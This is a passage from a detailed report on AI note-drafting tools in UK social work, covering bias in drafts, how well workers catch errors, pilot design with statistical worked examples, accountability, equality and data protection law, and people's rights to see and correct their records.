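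If a draft calls Ms Reed's son "Noel", the worker knows his name is Noah and can fix it in a second. To catch "struggles to regulate her emotions", the worker has to remember what Ms Reed actually said, notice that the draft goes further, and think of fairer wording. She may also have written the same phrase herself dozens of times, in which case it will look like competent work to her.

The social workers in the Institute's study noticed tone when the language was unlike their own. Bias that matches the office's habits is much harder to see, and making drafts sound more natural could hide it further. Morgan said that Magic Notes adapts to a worker's style if she rewrites text inside it, and he wants first-line managers to check that records don't look AI-generated. That is considerate to the families who will read them. But odd language helped to expose the Victorian court report, and a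 manager who checks for style might pass a fluent note that is wrong.

#### What one worker can see

Even a social worker who reads hundreds of drafts may not notice a difference in how they describe different groups. Parker gives low-level but persistent gender bias as an example of a problem that social workers may find harder to spot than wrong content.

Suppose a tool describes 12% of women and 8% of men as "anxious", although both groups said much the same things. A social worker who reads 100 notes about women and 100 about men would on average see the word 12 times and 8 times. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two percentages would typically vary by chance, is:

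√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) ≈ 0.042

Chance variation is about as large as the real gap of 0.04 that the worker is trying to detect. If she counted exactly 12 and 8, the p-value would be about 0.35. Roughly one worker in five would see "anxious" at least as often in the men's notes as in the women's.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level, the number of notes needed about each gender is:

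n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A worker who reads five notes a week about women and five about men would need almost three and a half years to read enough of them, and each note would have to be about a different person. The LSE audit found a smaller gap than this one between Gemma's use of "unable" for men and for women, so that gap would be even harder to notice. A large council produces enough notes in a few weeks, but somebody has to count them centrally and then run an identity-swap test to find out whether the tool caused the difference.

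### Trusting text that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine produces and to look less hard for evidence against it. The closest experiment to reviewing a case note comes from medicine. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes a study in which 20 American primary care doctors worked through a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Most of the doctors still thought the drafts were safe.

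Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the patients contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was all correct.

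Both experiments were small, and neither involved anyone who had met the patient. A social worker who remembers the visit should catch more factual errors, at least if she reviews the draft the same day. She may be no better at catching problems with tone, since she is unlikely to remember exactly what somebody said.

Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading a draft is a different task, but social workers could easily miss a larger share of errors as drafting tools improve and errors become rarer. If one draft in a hundred has a serious error and a social worker reviews ten a week, she will get one with a serious error about every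 ten weeks, and each clean draft in between gives her more reason to skim the next.

### Planting errors to test review

A council can test its review process by planting errors in drafts, much as airports test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The evaluator records short mock visits with actors, runs the recordings through the tool, corrects the drafts against the recordings, and then plants one error in some of them. Social workers watch each visit and review the draft later, as they would at work. For every draft, the evaluator notes whether the worker fixed any planted error, how long the review took, and whether the worker changed anything that was correct. The drafts without planted errors are essential because they help show whether a worker is noticing errors or simply rewriting every sentence, which would also remove the planted errors.

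Suppose 24 social workers each review 20 drafts, four of which contain an error. These results are invented:

| Planted error | Workers who fixed it | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| The child has the wrong name | 22 of 24 | 92% |
| The client reports suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned | 19 of 24 | 79% |
| One shout becomes "struggles to regulate her emotions" | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| The mother's call to the school is missing | 4 of 24 | 17% |

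The overall catch rate of 54% describes none of the four errors well. The separate rates are more useful because the evaluator can combine them with the results of a faithfulness check. If the tool turns an event into a trait in 10% of its drafts and workers catch 29% of those errors, about 7% of approved notes (0.10 × 0.71) still contain the error. In a council that produces 2,000 drafts a week, that is about 142 notes. With only 24 workers, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 15% to 49%, so the weekly number of notes with this error could be anywhere from about 100 to 170.

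The council could use the same test to find out what helps workers catch more errors. Half the workers could review their drafts within an hour of the visit and the other half three days later. Or half could have a protected twenty minutes to review each draft while the others fit the review in between calls. If workers with protected time caught more wrong names but no more problems with tone, the council would know that more time alone won't fix the descriptions.

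The test will probably overstate how many errors workers catch in everyday review. One faulty draft in five is far more than most workers would expect to see, and people who know they are being tested tend to read carefully. Spreading the drafts over several weeks would help. So would telling staff that the council won't use individual scores for discipline, since workers who fear discipline have good reason to check test drafts more thoroughly than real ones. The evaluator should never plant errors in live records, because a missed error would become a false statement about a real family.

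#### Reading the edit logs

An edit log stores the draft, the approved version and the times when the worker opened and saved the note. It can cover every note, so it shows how workers behave when nobody is testing them. A worker who approves a 600-word draft after 40 seconds can't have read it properly, since reading it takes about two and a half minutes. A longer time doesn't prove that she read it, because she may have left the draft open while doing something else.

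The number of edits alone is a poor measure of review. Workers may leave a draft untouched because it is accurate or because they didn't read it, and they may edit one heavily only to change its style. Morgan said that workers might at first have to rewrite some records completely to match their own tone. The evaluator should sort a sample of edits into corrected names, corrected facts, restored attributions, changed descriptions and added context. If a faithfulness check finds unsupported descriptions in a tenth of the drafts but workers hardly ever change a description, workers are missing most of them.

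If workers paste the draft into the case system and finish editing it there, the supplier's log will miss their last changes, so the evaluator needs the final note as well. She also has to save the drafts before the supplier deletes them.

Copying and pasting may be useful because it makes the worker stop before the note enters the file. Some of the people Bruff's team interviewed wanted to keep it as a separate step for this reason. Some councils are considering software that would transfer drafts automatically, but Morgan said he would refuse to use a version of Magic Notes that could write to his council's records. Planting errors in drafts could also show whether the pause improves checking.

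### Who answers for an error that gets through

Employers usually hold the social worker responsible for checking AI-drafted notes. In Dumfries and Galloway, she must edit every note and take ownership of it, in line with the code of conduct for Scottish social care staff. A good argument for this is that she is the only person in the process who heard the conversation, and a clear rule leaves no doubt about who should have checked. According to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, the British Association of Social Workers' guidance also puts ultimate accountability on the social worker, with greater liability if she uses AI on a personal device without permission. But it also asks employers to provide training and clear guidance, and to keep evaluating their tools.

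Critics reply that this makes the worker take the blame for faults she can't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She looked at accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and argued that blame tends to land on the human operator nearest to an automated system, even if the operator had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

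A social worker who approves AI drafts is in much the same position. She didn't choose the model or write its instructions, and she may have no say over the template or how many visits she makes in a day. Yet the Institute warns that she could face professional or legal consequences for the tool's mistakes. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* contrasts this full accountability with the lack of training and guidance. Bruff asked whether social workers should be responsible for decisions made in Silicon Valley.

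Detailed rules on checking might protect her, but not everyone wants them. *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, from the regulator Social Work England, describes a debate about whether prescriptive guidance would contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own practice. The worry seems misplaced, since surgeons follow checklists and are still accountable for their operations.

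Defenders of the tools point out that tired people also write bad notes. Morgan said his own records were very detailed when he first qualified and became shorter and less revealing as he gained experience and ran out of time. Parker accepts that AI drafts, used responsibly, may prove as good as a stretched social worker's own notes or better, which a direct comparison could settle. If they do, that would be a strong reason to use a tool, but not to hold the worker responsible for all its faults. A fault in a shared tool also spreads further than one person's bad habits, because it can appear in every team's notes at once.

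A fairer rule would divide responsibility according to who could have found the error. The worker can reasonably answer for what she knew from the visit, such as a name, who made an allegation, or whether anybody mentioned suicide, provided that she had time to check. The council should answer for giving her that time, for the choice of tool and template, and for patterns that appear only across hundreds of notes. The supplier should answer for what its model does with an accurate transcript. England's chief social worker for children, Isabelle Trowler, supports at least part of this in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), where she says that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. The same announcement highlights a pilot in Swindon that cut the time for writing up an assessment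 from four hours to an hour and a half, but gives no figure for how much of that time was spent checking.

Deleting the recording makes the worker's position worse. Hilborne reports that Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warned that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a parent then tells a family court, "I didn't say that," the court must weigh the parent's word against a note the worker approved. Lefley also warns that a parent could falsely dispute an accurate note, knowing that nobody can disprove the claim. Keeping the recording would help protect parents from faulty drafts and workers from false complaints, but councils would then hold many hours of private family conversations. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers and people with experience of care to help decide how to balance these concerns.

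### What the public expects from review

People care a great deal whether somebody checks the draft. Meers, Leishman and Salter surveyed 1,127 carers in England and randomly assigned each to read one of three versions of an invented needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third was the same as the second but didn't mention a check.

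Jed Meers gave the main results at the CELCIS webinar. Without the check, ratings dropped sharply on almost every measure, including whether the process was impartial and whether the person could express themselves. With the check, the AI version did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the council had enough information for a fair decision. It did worse on privacy and on whether the council treated the person as a person, not just a case. Using the tool could also affect what people thought of the council in general.

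Meers and colleagues sorted the carers' written comments into four attitudes. "Enthusiasts" liked the idea. "Cautious adopters", the majority, accepted it if a human checked the output and people had a proper chance to consent. "Pragmatists" disliked it but thought overstretched services had little choice. The "resistant" didn't want AI in social care at all, and they were more common among older participants. This matters in adult care because it serves many older people.

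The carers came from an online survey panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people who need care. They were also judging a story rather than their own assessment. They were told only that a social worker had checked the summary, so they may have pictured a line-by-line check and might have been less reassured by a two-minute skim.

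## Running a pilot and deciding whether to use a tool

A council can run a pilot before it bases its budget on a tool, to find out how long careful checking takes and how many errors remain afterwards. The pilots that councils and suppliers have published mostly measured time.

### Time saved in published pilots

The most quoted figure is a 63% cut in administrative time, reported by Swindon Borough Council, in the south-west of England, in *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024). In the trial, 19 social workers and one support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings between April and July 2024. The figure seems to refer to the time spent writing up assessments under the Care Act, which fell from four hours to one and a half, or by 62.5%. According to *Magic Notes for adult social care*, a case study from Socitm, the professional body for council technology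 staff, the evaluation used baseline studies of time and surveys of practitioners.

Neither account mentions a comparison group or a count of errors, or shows how much of the hour and a half was spent checking the draft. Each person used the tool in only about nine meetings, so the pilot can't show how carefully they would check their two-hundredth draft.

The average conversation also got shorter, from 90 minutes to 35. (The Department of Health and Social Care, which still cited the pilot in November 2026, gives 30.) Swindon counts this as a benefit, and it may be one if workers used to spend much of the visit typing. But in 35 minutes, Mr Okafor might never get to mention his falls in the bath.

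Dumfries and Galloway reported saving "up to nine hours a week on average". Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that this figure came from staff reports and data during a pilot in the adult support and protection team, which he chose partly because it had many vacancies. He didn't describe the data, and "up to" leaves it unclear whether nine hours was the typical saving or the largest. The council had already studied how its children's social workers spend their time and, as of February 2026, planned to repeat that study after a year of full use. The repeat study would be better evidence of time saved, but it wouldn't show whether the notes had improved.

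In a post for the trade body techUK (2025), Beam reported an average saving of seven hours a week in Kent, where 29 practitioners took part. Beam's *From paperwork to people* describes the evaluation, by the firm Unity Insights, as independent. An independent evaluation is better than a council or supplier assessing its own project, but Beam wrote both of these summaries. Solihull's 12-week pilot cost £25,000 for 20 staff, according to *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, a case study by CIPFA, the public finance accountants' body. All 20 volunteered, so they were probably keener on the tool and quicker to learn it than their colleagues.

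Fewer pilots assessed quality. Beam commissioned two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute to study 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden. The staff rated Magic Notes 4.26 out of 5 on average. Community Care reports that some of the 11 people interviewed had found assumptions about a person's needs or understanding in the drafts. One said that the tool was "almost making professional judgements". Some staff therefore noticed unsupported characterizations, but a satisfaction score doesn't measure how many they missed. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute likewise found that assessments across 17 councils put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people.

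### Designing a better pilot

To judge whether a tool would make its files better or worse, a council should compare notes drafted with the tool to the notes its workers write now, because those are what people will get if the council turns the tool down.

AI drafts are better compared with workers' own notes than with perfect ones, a standard that would rule out every tool and probably every social worker. All the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues checked had at least one material discrepancy. If one in ten AI-drafted notes contained a serious error, that would be alarming on its own, but it would be an improvement if the rate for workers' own notes were one in five. The comparison can also count against a tool, since a fluent draft may look impressive until someone reads an experienced worker's note about a similar visit.

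AI-drafted notes aren't good enough if they only match staff-written notes that are poor. If a fifth of each contain serious errors, the council has a problem to fix whether or not it buys a tool.

#### Assigning the visits

If workers choose when to use the tool, they will probably choose the simpler visits, and the drafts will look better than they should. The evaluator should therefore decide at random whether the worker writes the note herself or reviews an AI draft, and tell her shortly before each visit. Each worker does both, so a difference between the two sets of notes can't be due to keener staff choosing the tool.

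The evaluator needs a recording of every visit, with the person's agreement, because she can't check a handwritten note without one. Workers who write by hand must not see the transcript. They may still write more carefully than usual because they know somebody will check, which would bias the comparison slightly against the tool. Workers who review AI drafts will probably be more careful too, so the pilot may understate the errors in both groups.

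#### Rating without knowing the author

Raters who know that software wrote a note may judge it more harshly or more leniently. To prevent this, the evaluator puts all the notes into the same template and font and removes the workers' names. She doesn't change the wording, since that is what she is testing. The raters then score every note against its recording, using the rating guide and the same list of decision-relevant facts.

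Raters may still recognise an AI draft from its style. The evaluator can check by asking them to guess whether AI or a social worker drafted each note. With 100 notes, half of each kind, a rater guessing at random would get about 50 right, and would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. A rater who gets 80 right can tell the difference, and the council should treat her ratings with more caution.

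Raters should score the approved notes, because those enter the file. Scoring the unedited drafts as well shows how much of the quality comes from the tool and how much from the worker's corrections. If raters find a serious error in an approved note, the worker has to correct the live record immediately, without waiting for the pilot to end.

#### Including enough cases from each group

Suppose that 20% of handwritten notes and 10% of AI-drafted notes contain a serious error. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 200 notes of each kind. If she split 184 meetings, the number in Swindon's pilot, into two groups of 92, her chance of detecting it would be about 50%.

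A pilot can include enough visits overall but very few people from a particular group. If 8% of visits involve an interpreter, about 16 of 200 visits will. Even if the raters found no serious errors in those 16 notes, the true rate could be as high as 17%. So the evaluator should add visits with interpreters until she has at least 60. If the raters found no serious errors in those, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The same applies to people with speech impairments, strong regional accents or memory problems. When she calculates the overall error rate, she has to give these extra visits less weight, or the result won't reflect the council's normal work.

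This part of the pilot shows who gets worse notes. It can't show whether the tool would describe the same person differently if only their gender changed, so an identity-swap test on invented or old sources should run alongside it.

#### Counting the time spent on review

The council should time each note from the end of the visit until the approved note is in the file, including time spent waiting for the draft, reading it, correcting it and pasting it into the file. It should add training and managers' checks as separate costs.

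Here are invented results from a pilot that tested two ways of reviewing drafts, with 200 notes in each row:

| How the note was made | Minutes per note | Notes with a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 60 | 24 (12%) |
| AI draft, reviewed between other tasks | 15 | 36 (18%) |
| AI draft, reviewed in protected time | 35 | 20 (10%) |

Reviewing AI drafts between other tasks cuts the time spent on notes by 75%, compared with 42% for review in protected time. If a pilot measured only time, reviewing between tasks would look best, even though it produces the most errors. It would still look best if the time were divided by the share of sound notes. That calculation counts a faulty note only as wasted effort, but the note also leaves a false description in someone's file. It is safer to rule out any method that makes the notes worse and then compare how long the remaining methods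 take.

#### Fixing the pass marks

People who have spent six months and £25,000 on a tool will be tempted to decide afterwards that its results were good enough. The council should write down the pass marks before the first visit and publish them. For example, it could require that:

- approved AI-drafted notes contain serious errors no more than 5 percentage points more often than handwritten notes
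- no group named in advance has a serious error rate above a stated limit
- the identity-swap test finds no gap above 2 points in any of ten phrases from the council's own decision letters
- the tool still saves time after a full review.

Finding no significant difference is not enough to pass the first rule, because a small pilot can miss a real difference. In the table, notes from protected review had a serious error rate 2 points lower than handwritten notes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points lower to 4 points higher. This method passes because even the top of that interval is within the 5-point limit. With a 3-point limit, 200 notes of each kind would not have been enough for it to pass. Notes reviewed between other tasks had a rate 6 points higher than handwritten notes, and the true gap could be as large as 13 points, so that method fails. The council should budget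 for a saving of 42%.

Coram's *Kingston Council's integration of Magic Notes* (2025), which the council and Beam wrote, reports 96% accuracy for transcripts against Kingston's target of 85%. If accuracy means the share of correct words, a transcript of an hour of talk could have met the target with about 1,350 wrong words. The target also covered only transcripts, so the tool could have met it while misdescribing people in every summary.

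### National guidance and what councils asked for

England's guidance of 20 November 2026 covers children's and adult services. It is mainly for councils, but the Department for Education expects its principles to apply to other organisations that provide social care. It sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and gives practical advice. There is a separate quick guide for practitioners. The government wants the guidance to be a single national reference point and plans to add more resources. The guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties, but existing equality and data protection law still binds councils.

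The government did not list bias testing among the guidance's subjects when it announced the guidance. A council should check both documents for a minimum standard, but will probably still have to choose its own phrases, sample sizes and pass marks.

Scotland's social care regulator, the SSSC, gives individual workers more direct instructions on bias. Its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) asks them to challenge biased decisions, never to use AI as their only source of information, and to report inaccuracies to their manager straight away. This is sound advice, but workers can't challenge a bias that is too small to see in one caseload.

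Councils seem to know that they need more help with this. Lacey wrote up discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a care improvement charity, held in July and August 2026 with four suppliers and two sector bodies, and in a meeting of 54 people. Lacey calls this early intelligence, not formal research. Contributors said that AI-generated inference was poorly understood, and that a summary might shape a worker's judgement even when the worker remained responsible for the final record. They asked how a record should show that AI had helped to draft it and that the worker had made the final judgement.

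Contributors also thought councils should monitor the accuracy of summaries separately from that of transcripts, and look for critical omissions, bias and disrespectful language. Lacey doesn't propose a test for any of these, and lists how much auditing AI drafts need as an open question. Contributors pointed out that time savings are much easier to demonstrate than fairness.

Several contributors advised against long pilots without clear objectives and preferred short ones with a defined outcome. This is good advice as long as a short pilot still covers enough visits, although suppliers also benefit from a quick decision.

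### Equality and data protection duties

The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers characteristics such as age, disability, race, religion and sex, and it continues after the council has bought the tool. Many councils use an equality impact assessment to record how they have met it.

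In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had breached this duty by never trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had clearly shown that it was biased. The supplier had kept some details confidential for commercial reasons, but the court held that this didn't relieve the force of the duty. A council could face a similar challenge if it accepts, without evidence, a supplier's assurance that its drafting tool is fair.

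The duty doesn't protect everyone a draft might misdescribe. Being homeless or poor is not a protected characteristic under the Act, although some tests of medical AI have found that mentioning homelessness changes the output. An assessment limited to the protected characteristics could therefore leave out the people a housing team sees every day.

UK law separately requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe what will happen to the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the council must consult the data protection regulator before it starts. Solihull completed its assessment before its pilot began.

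The quality of this assessment depends on how the council describes the tool. If a draft turns one shout into "struggles to regulate her emotions", the file contains an opinion that nobody expressed during the visit. The assessment should list that as a risk, along with the more familiar ones about hackers and servers. OVIC, the Victorian privacy regulator, argues that when a public chatbot generates personal information, including an opinion about somebody, the organisation has collected new information. Victorian law doesn't apply in Scotland, but OVIC's approach fits AI summaries better than Morgan's does. He said that his council isn't gathering new data or using data differently, because the tool only transcribes conversations, which would leave little new to assess.

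### Approving, restricting or banning a tool

Passing a pilot counts only for the kinds of work the pilot included. Good results on routine reviews of older people's care are weak evidence of how a tool will perform on child protection conferences, so whoever approves the tool should list the teams, documents and templates the approval covers.

#### Transcription only

If the transcripts pass and the summaries fail, the council can let workers use the transcript and write the note themselves. This removes most of the risk from the tool's choice of details, words and headings, and still lets workers look at the person instead of a laptop. The transcript may still contain misheard words or attribute speech to the wrong person. Workers also save much less time, because they still have to turn an hour of talk into a page.

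The limit is hard to enforce when the same software also rewrites text. In September 2026, a family court in Truro considered reports by an independent social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) reports that the judge saw no significant problem with using it to transcribe conversations or correct grammar and spelling. The social worker had told the court that Copilot played no part in her professional analysis, but later reports contained remarks that appeared to come from the AI. One of these remarks concerned how persuasive a report was, well beyond grammar and spelling, and described a version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge also said that the rule requiring expert witnesses to account for other people's help could apply to AI.

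A council that chooses to use only transcription should therefore ask the supplier to switch off the other functions, because a tired worker may still click "improve" even if a policy forbids it.

#### Excluding sensitive work

Councils can also approve a tool for most notes and keep it out of documents where one phrase can decide the outcome. Kenney reports in *DfE guidance suggests schools use AI to draft SEND support plans* that government-backed guidance takes this approach for schools, which can use AI to draft support plans for pupils with special educational needs but shouldn't let it write statutory documents such as education, health and care plans.

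Mental capacity assessments are a strong candidate for exclusion. In England and Wales, the worker has to judge whether someone can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. Suppose the worker asks a woman what her tablets are for, and she answers, "They're for my... is it my heart? No, that's my sister." A draft that reads "She knows that her tablets are for her heart" leaves out the hesitation and the mistake, which the worker needs as evidence. The people who spoke to Lacey were still asking whether AI should have any role in these assessments, although Swindon had already included them in its 2024 pilot.

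Even if a council bans AI from court reports, AI-drafted descriptions can still end up in them. A social worker may type every word of a report herself and still take "history of non-engagement" from a chronology that software drafted. A council that adopts such a ban therefore also needs a rule that workers check any damaging description against the earliest record of it.

#### Banning

A ban makes sense for free public chatbots, where the council can't control what happens to a family's details. But if the council bans all AI drafting, some workers will carry on secretly, and it can't audit drafts it doesn't know about. Several people told Lacey that withholding AI could lead to unmanaged use.

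Victoria's experience should have been informative, since its child protection department was ordered to block ChatGPT and similar tools for two years after the faulty court report. The order was due to end on 5 November 2026. As of early December, neither OVIC nor the department seems to have announced whether the blocks ended, continued or were replaced. No one appears to have published an evaluation of whether staff complied or used the tools on their own phones.

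The end of the order wouldn't allow workers to put case details into a public chatbot. In its June 2026 guidance, OVIC still tells Victorian public bodies not to enter personal information into these tools, or use them to make decisions or assessments that may have consequences for people. OVIC has separate guidance for software that organisations buy and control, so the more open question in Victoria is probably whether child protection staff should get a specialist tool.

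If a British council's pilot goes well, the most defensible choice is to approve the tool for the kinds of routine notes the pilot covered, exclude capacity assessments and court reports until someone has tested the tool on those too, and ban public chatbots for casework. If the pilot fails, the council should say so publicly, since other councils are probably considering the same product.

### Contract terms and monitoring

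A pilot tests one version of a tool, but the supplier may replace the language model behind it the following month. The tool could then start describing women as "independent" more often, even though the interface looks the same. The contract should require notice, perhaps 30 days, before any change to the model, the speech recognition software, the built-in prompts or the templates. It should also let the council keep the old version until it has tested the new one, although a supplier that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise this for long.

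The evaluator keeps a fixed set of about 100 recordings so that she can repeat tests quickly. Most are mock visits by actors, to avoid storing private conversations for years. After each change to the tool, she runs the set again and compares the old and new drafts of each recording. She shouldn't rely on the totals, because even if both versions make serious errors in ten drafts, the errors may be in different recordings, and all the new ones could involve speakers with strong accents.

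The contract also has to give auditors access to the unedited drafts, the prompts, the model version used for each draft and the supplier's own test results. The council's auditors should be able to run tests without the supplier choosing the recordings or seeing the drafts first. In Ontario, companies produced their sample notes unobserved, which a contract can easily forbid. At Newcastle City Council, Beam has access to data only during a 12-month project extension. The council reviews the work monthly and quarterly and plans a formal evaluation at the end. Those reviews would be a good time to examine how drafts describe people.

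Between model changes, a monthly sample can show whether quality is slipping. Suppose that 5% of approved notes normally contain a serious error and raters read 50 random notes a month. They would usually find two or three notes with serious errors. If the council investigates whenever raters find six or more, it will have a false alarm about once every two years. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the chance of triggering an investigation is 38% in any one month and about 77% within three months. Because sampling can miss a sudden problem for weeks, the council also needs reports from staff.

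Kingston already asks staff for feedback and gets a weekly digest, which the council and Beam use to adjust templates and see where training is needed. According to the Local Government Association, staff record how much time they save and what they do with it. Adding a button that sends the draft sentence, the correction and the type of error would be a small change. Somebody has to read the reports from all teams together, because a manager who hears about one false mention of drinking can't know whether other teams have had the same error.

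The contract should let the council suspend the tool without paying a penalty if it fails a repeat test. It should also require the supplier to acknowledge serious errors within days, investigate them, and tell its other customers when the same fault could affect them. Lacey's contributors valued regional networks, but said that councils share problems inconsistently and that sharing sometimes depends on one person's initiative. The Ada Lovelace Institute has asked the government to require transparency reports and set up a centre to study what works, which would make it less likely that each council has to discover the same fault for itself.

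### Job cuts and time for review

Whether workers have enough time to check drafts depends on what a council does with the hours AI saves. In November 2026, Worcestershire County Council was consulting on removing the equivalent of 22 full-time posts in children's and adult social care, with AI taking on administrative work. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that social workers would get Beam Notes to draft reports from their meetings, which could free 20% to 30% of their time. In a 37-hour week, that would be about seven to eleven hours.

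The union Unison said it was deeply concerned and called the posts "critical to safeguarding". The council's deputy leader, Adam Kent, described AI as a way to transform services, not remove staff, and expected it to improve accuracy and productivity. The council faces a budget gap of £98 million next year and plans to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs in total.

The time a tool saves can be taken up by other work. In a hypothetical team, ten social workers each save eight hours a week, or 80 hours in total. The council then removes two administrative posts of 37 hours each, and the social workers take over that work. That leaves six hours a week, or 36 minutes per person. If each social worker approves ten drafts a week, they have less than four minutes a draft for any checking beyond what they did in the pilot.

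If workers in the pilot checked every draft properly, the council can use the eight hours saved without making the notes worse. If they skimmed the drafts, the saving includes time they should have spent checking, and cutting posts would leave the remaining staff without enough time to check properly. Worcestershire's figure of 20% to 30% is a forecast, so the council should find out how thoroughly workers checked the drafts before it cuts any posts.

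The council might answer that a £98 million gap would force it to cut posts anyway. The fair comparison would then be between the smaller workforce with and without the tool, and it could well do better with the tool. It would still be wrong to present the remaining staff's review as a reliable safeguard without measuring it again after the cuts.

In Dumfries and Galloway, by contrast, Morgan said the tool was never meant to save money, because his social workers were already too busy. He said some other areas had used the freed time to give workers more cases. In early 2025, the British Association of Social Workers asked whether saved time would go into relationships with people or just into bigger caseloads. The people who spoke to Lacey in 2026 worried that pressure for savings could rush councils into using AI before they had considered its ethical and legal effects.

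A council can protect review by including the time it takes when setting caseloads. If the pilot found that a proper check takes 20 minutes and a worker approves ten drafts a week, she needs three hours and 20 minutes a week for checking. The council can use the edit logs to check whether she still takes that long six months after the posts have been cut.

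## How people can see and correct their records

Even a worker with time to check every draft will approve some unfair sentences. The person described is the most likely to notice them later, but may never see the notes.

Suppose a social worker records a visit to Ms Hall on 3 March. "You're the fourth one this year," says Ms Hall. "I'm sick of telling it all again, and nobody ever rings me back." The AI draft reads, "Mother is hostile to professionals," and the worker approves it. In May, Ms Hall finds the sentence in a report for a child protection conference, where professionals discuss whether her child needs a protection plan. She wants it removed from her file.

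### Getting the file and the recording

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, gives people a right to copies of the information an organisation holds about them. Ms Hall can ask the council for her records in person or in writing. This is normally free, and the council usually has a month to reply.

Someone who disputes a sentence in their case note should also ask for any audio recordings and transcripts the organisation still holds. The right of access covers these too, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which is guidance on tools that listen to a conversation and draft notes from it. They should also request the unedited draft and the edit log, which would show whether the tool or the worker wrote the sentence.

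If the council uses Magic Notes, Beam will have deleted the recording and transcript by 1 July, so a request in September would be too late. A request in May should save the recording, because NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion once a request arrives.

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the council can withhold social work records if releasing them would be likely to prejudice its work by causing serious harm to somebody's physical or mental health. It may also remove information about other people, such as a neighbour who reported a concern, but it can't normally remove a social worker's name on that ground. Ms Hall needs the name to know whose opinion the sentence is supposed to be.

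### Fact and opinion

Data protection law requires personal information to be accurate, and the Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A wrong date of birth clearly meets that definition, but describing someone as "hostile" looks more like an opinion.

Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, a recorded opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees with it, or even because it later proves wrong. But the record must make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. If the opinion was based on wrong information, the record should show that too.

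"Mother is hostile to professionals" fails this test because it presents an opinion as fact, without naming who held it. The council could correct it to "On 3 March the social worker thought Ms Hall was hostile, because she complained about unreturned calls." The word "hostile" would still be in the file, but a reader could see how little evidence supported it. The ICO notes that people will probably give less weight to an opinion formed in a brief meeting than to one based on long acquaintance.

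Ms Hall can also argue that the sentence contains a factual claim. "Professionals" is plural and "is" suggests a settled pattern, so the sentence is arguably misleading if its only basis is one complaint to one worker.

#### When software wrote the opinion

A language model has no view of Ms Hall, so the opinion can belong only to the worker who approved the sentence. It is fair to treat it as the worker's opinion if she read the sentence, agreed with it and can give her reasons. But if the worker skimmed the draft and never noticed the sentence, nobody thought Ms Hall was hostile, and a file that presents this as a professional's judgement is factually wrong. That seems to be Ms Hall's best argument, although no UK court appears to have ruled on it.

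ICO guidance on other software offers some support. The ICO says that a credit score may look like an opinion but is the result of statistical analysis, and that the organisation must make sure the data behind it are accurate. Stevens & Bolton's *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection*, a law firm's summary, reports that when an AI output is a statistically informed guess, the organisation's records should make clear that it isn't a fact. Another law firm's summary, Fox Rothschild's *The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office has issued guidance* (2024), says that when a model summarises customers' complaints, its summaries must reflect the documents and also be correct about the customer. A case note could match its transcript but be incorrect about the person if the transcript was wrong.

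NHS England suggests adding a line to each AI-drafted letter or summary to disclose that software helped write it. According to CASCAIDr, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a similar disclosure on care records, such as a watermark. Ms Hall would then know to ask for the unedited draft, but a label on a whole note can't show her which sentences the worker wrote or thought about.

### Asking for a correction

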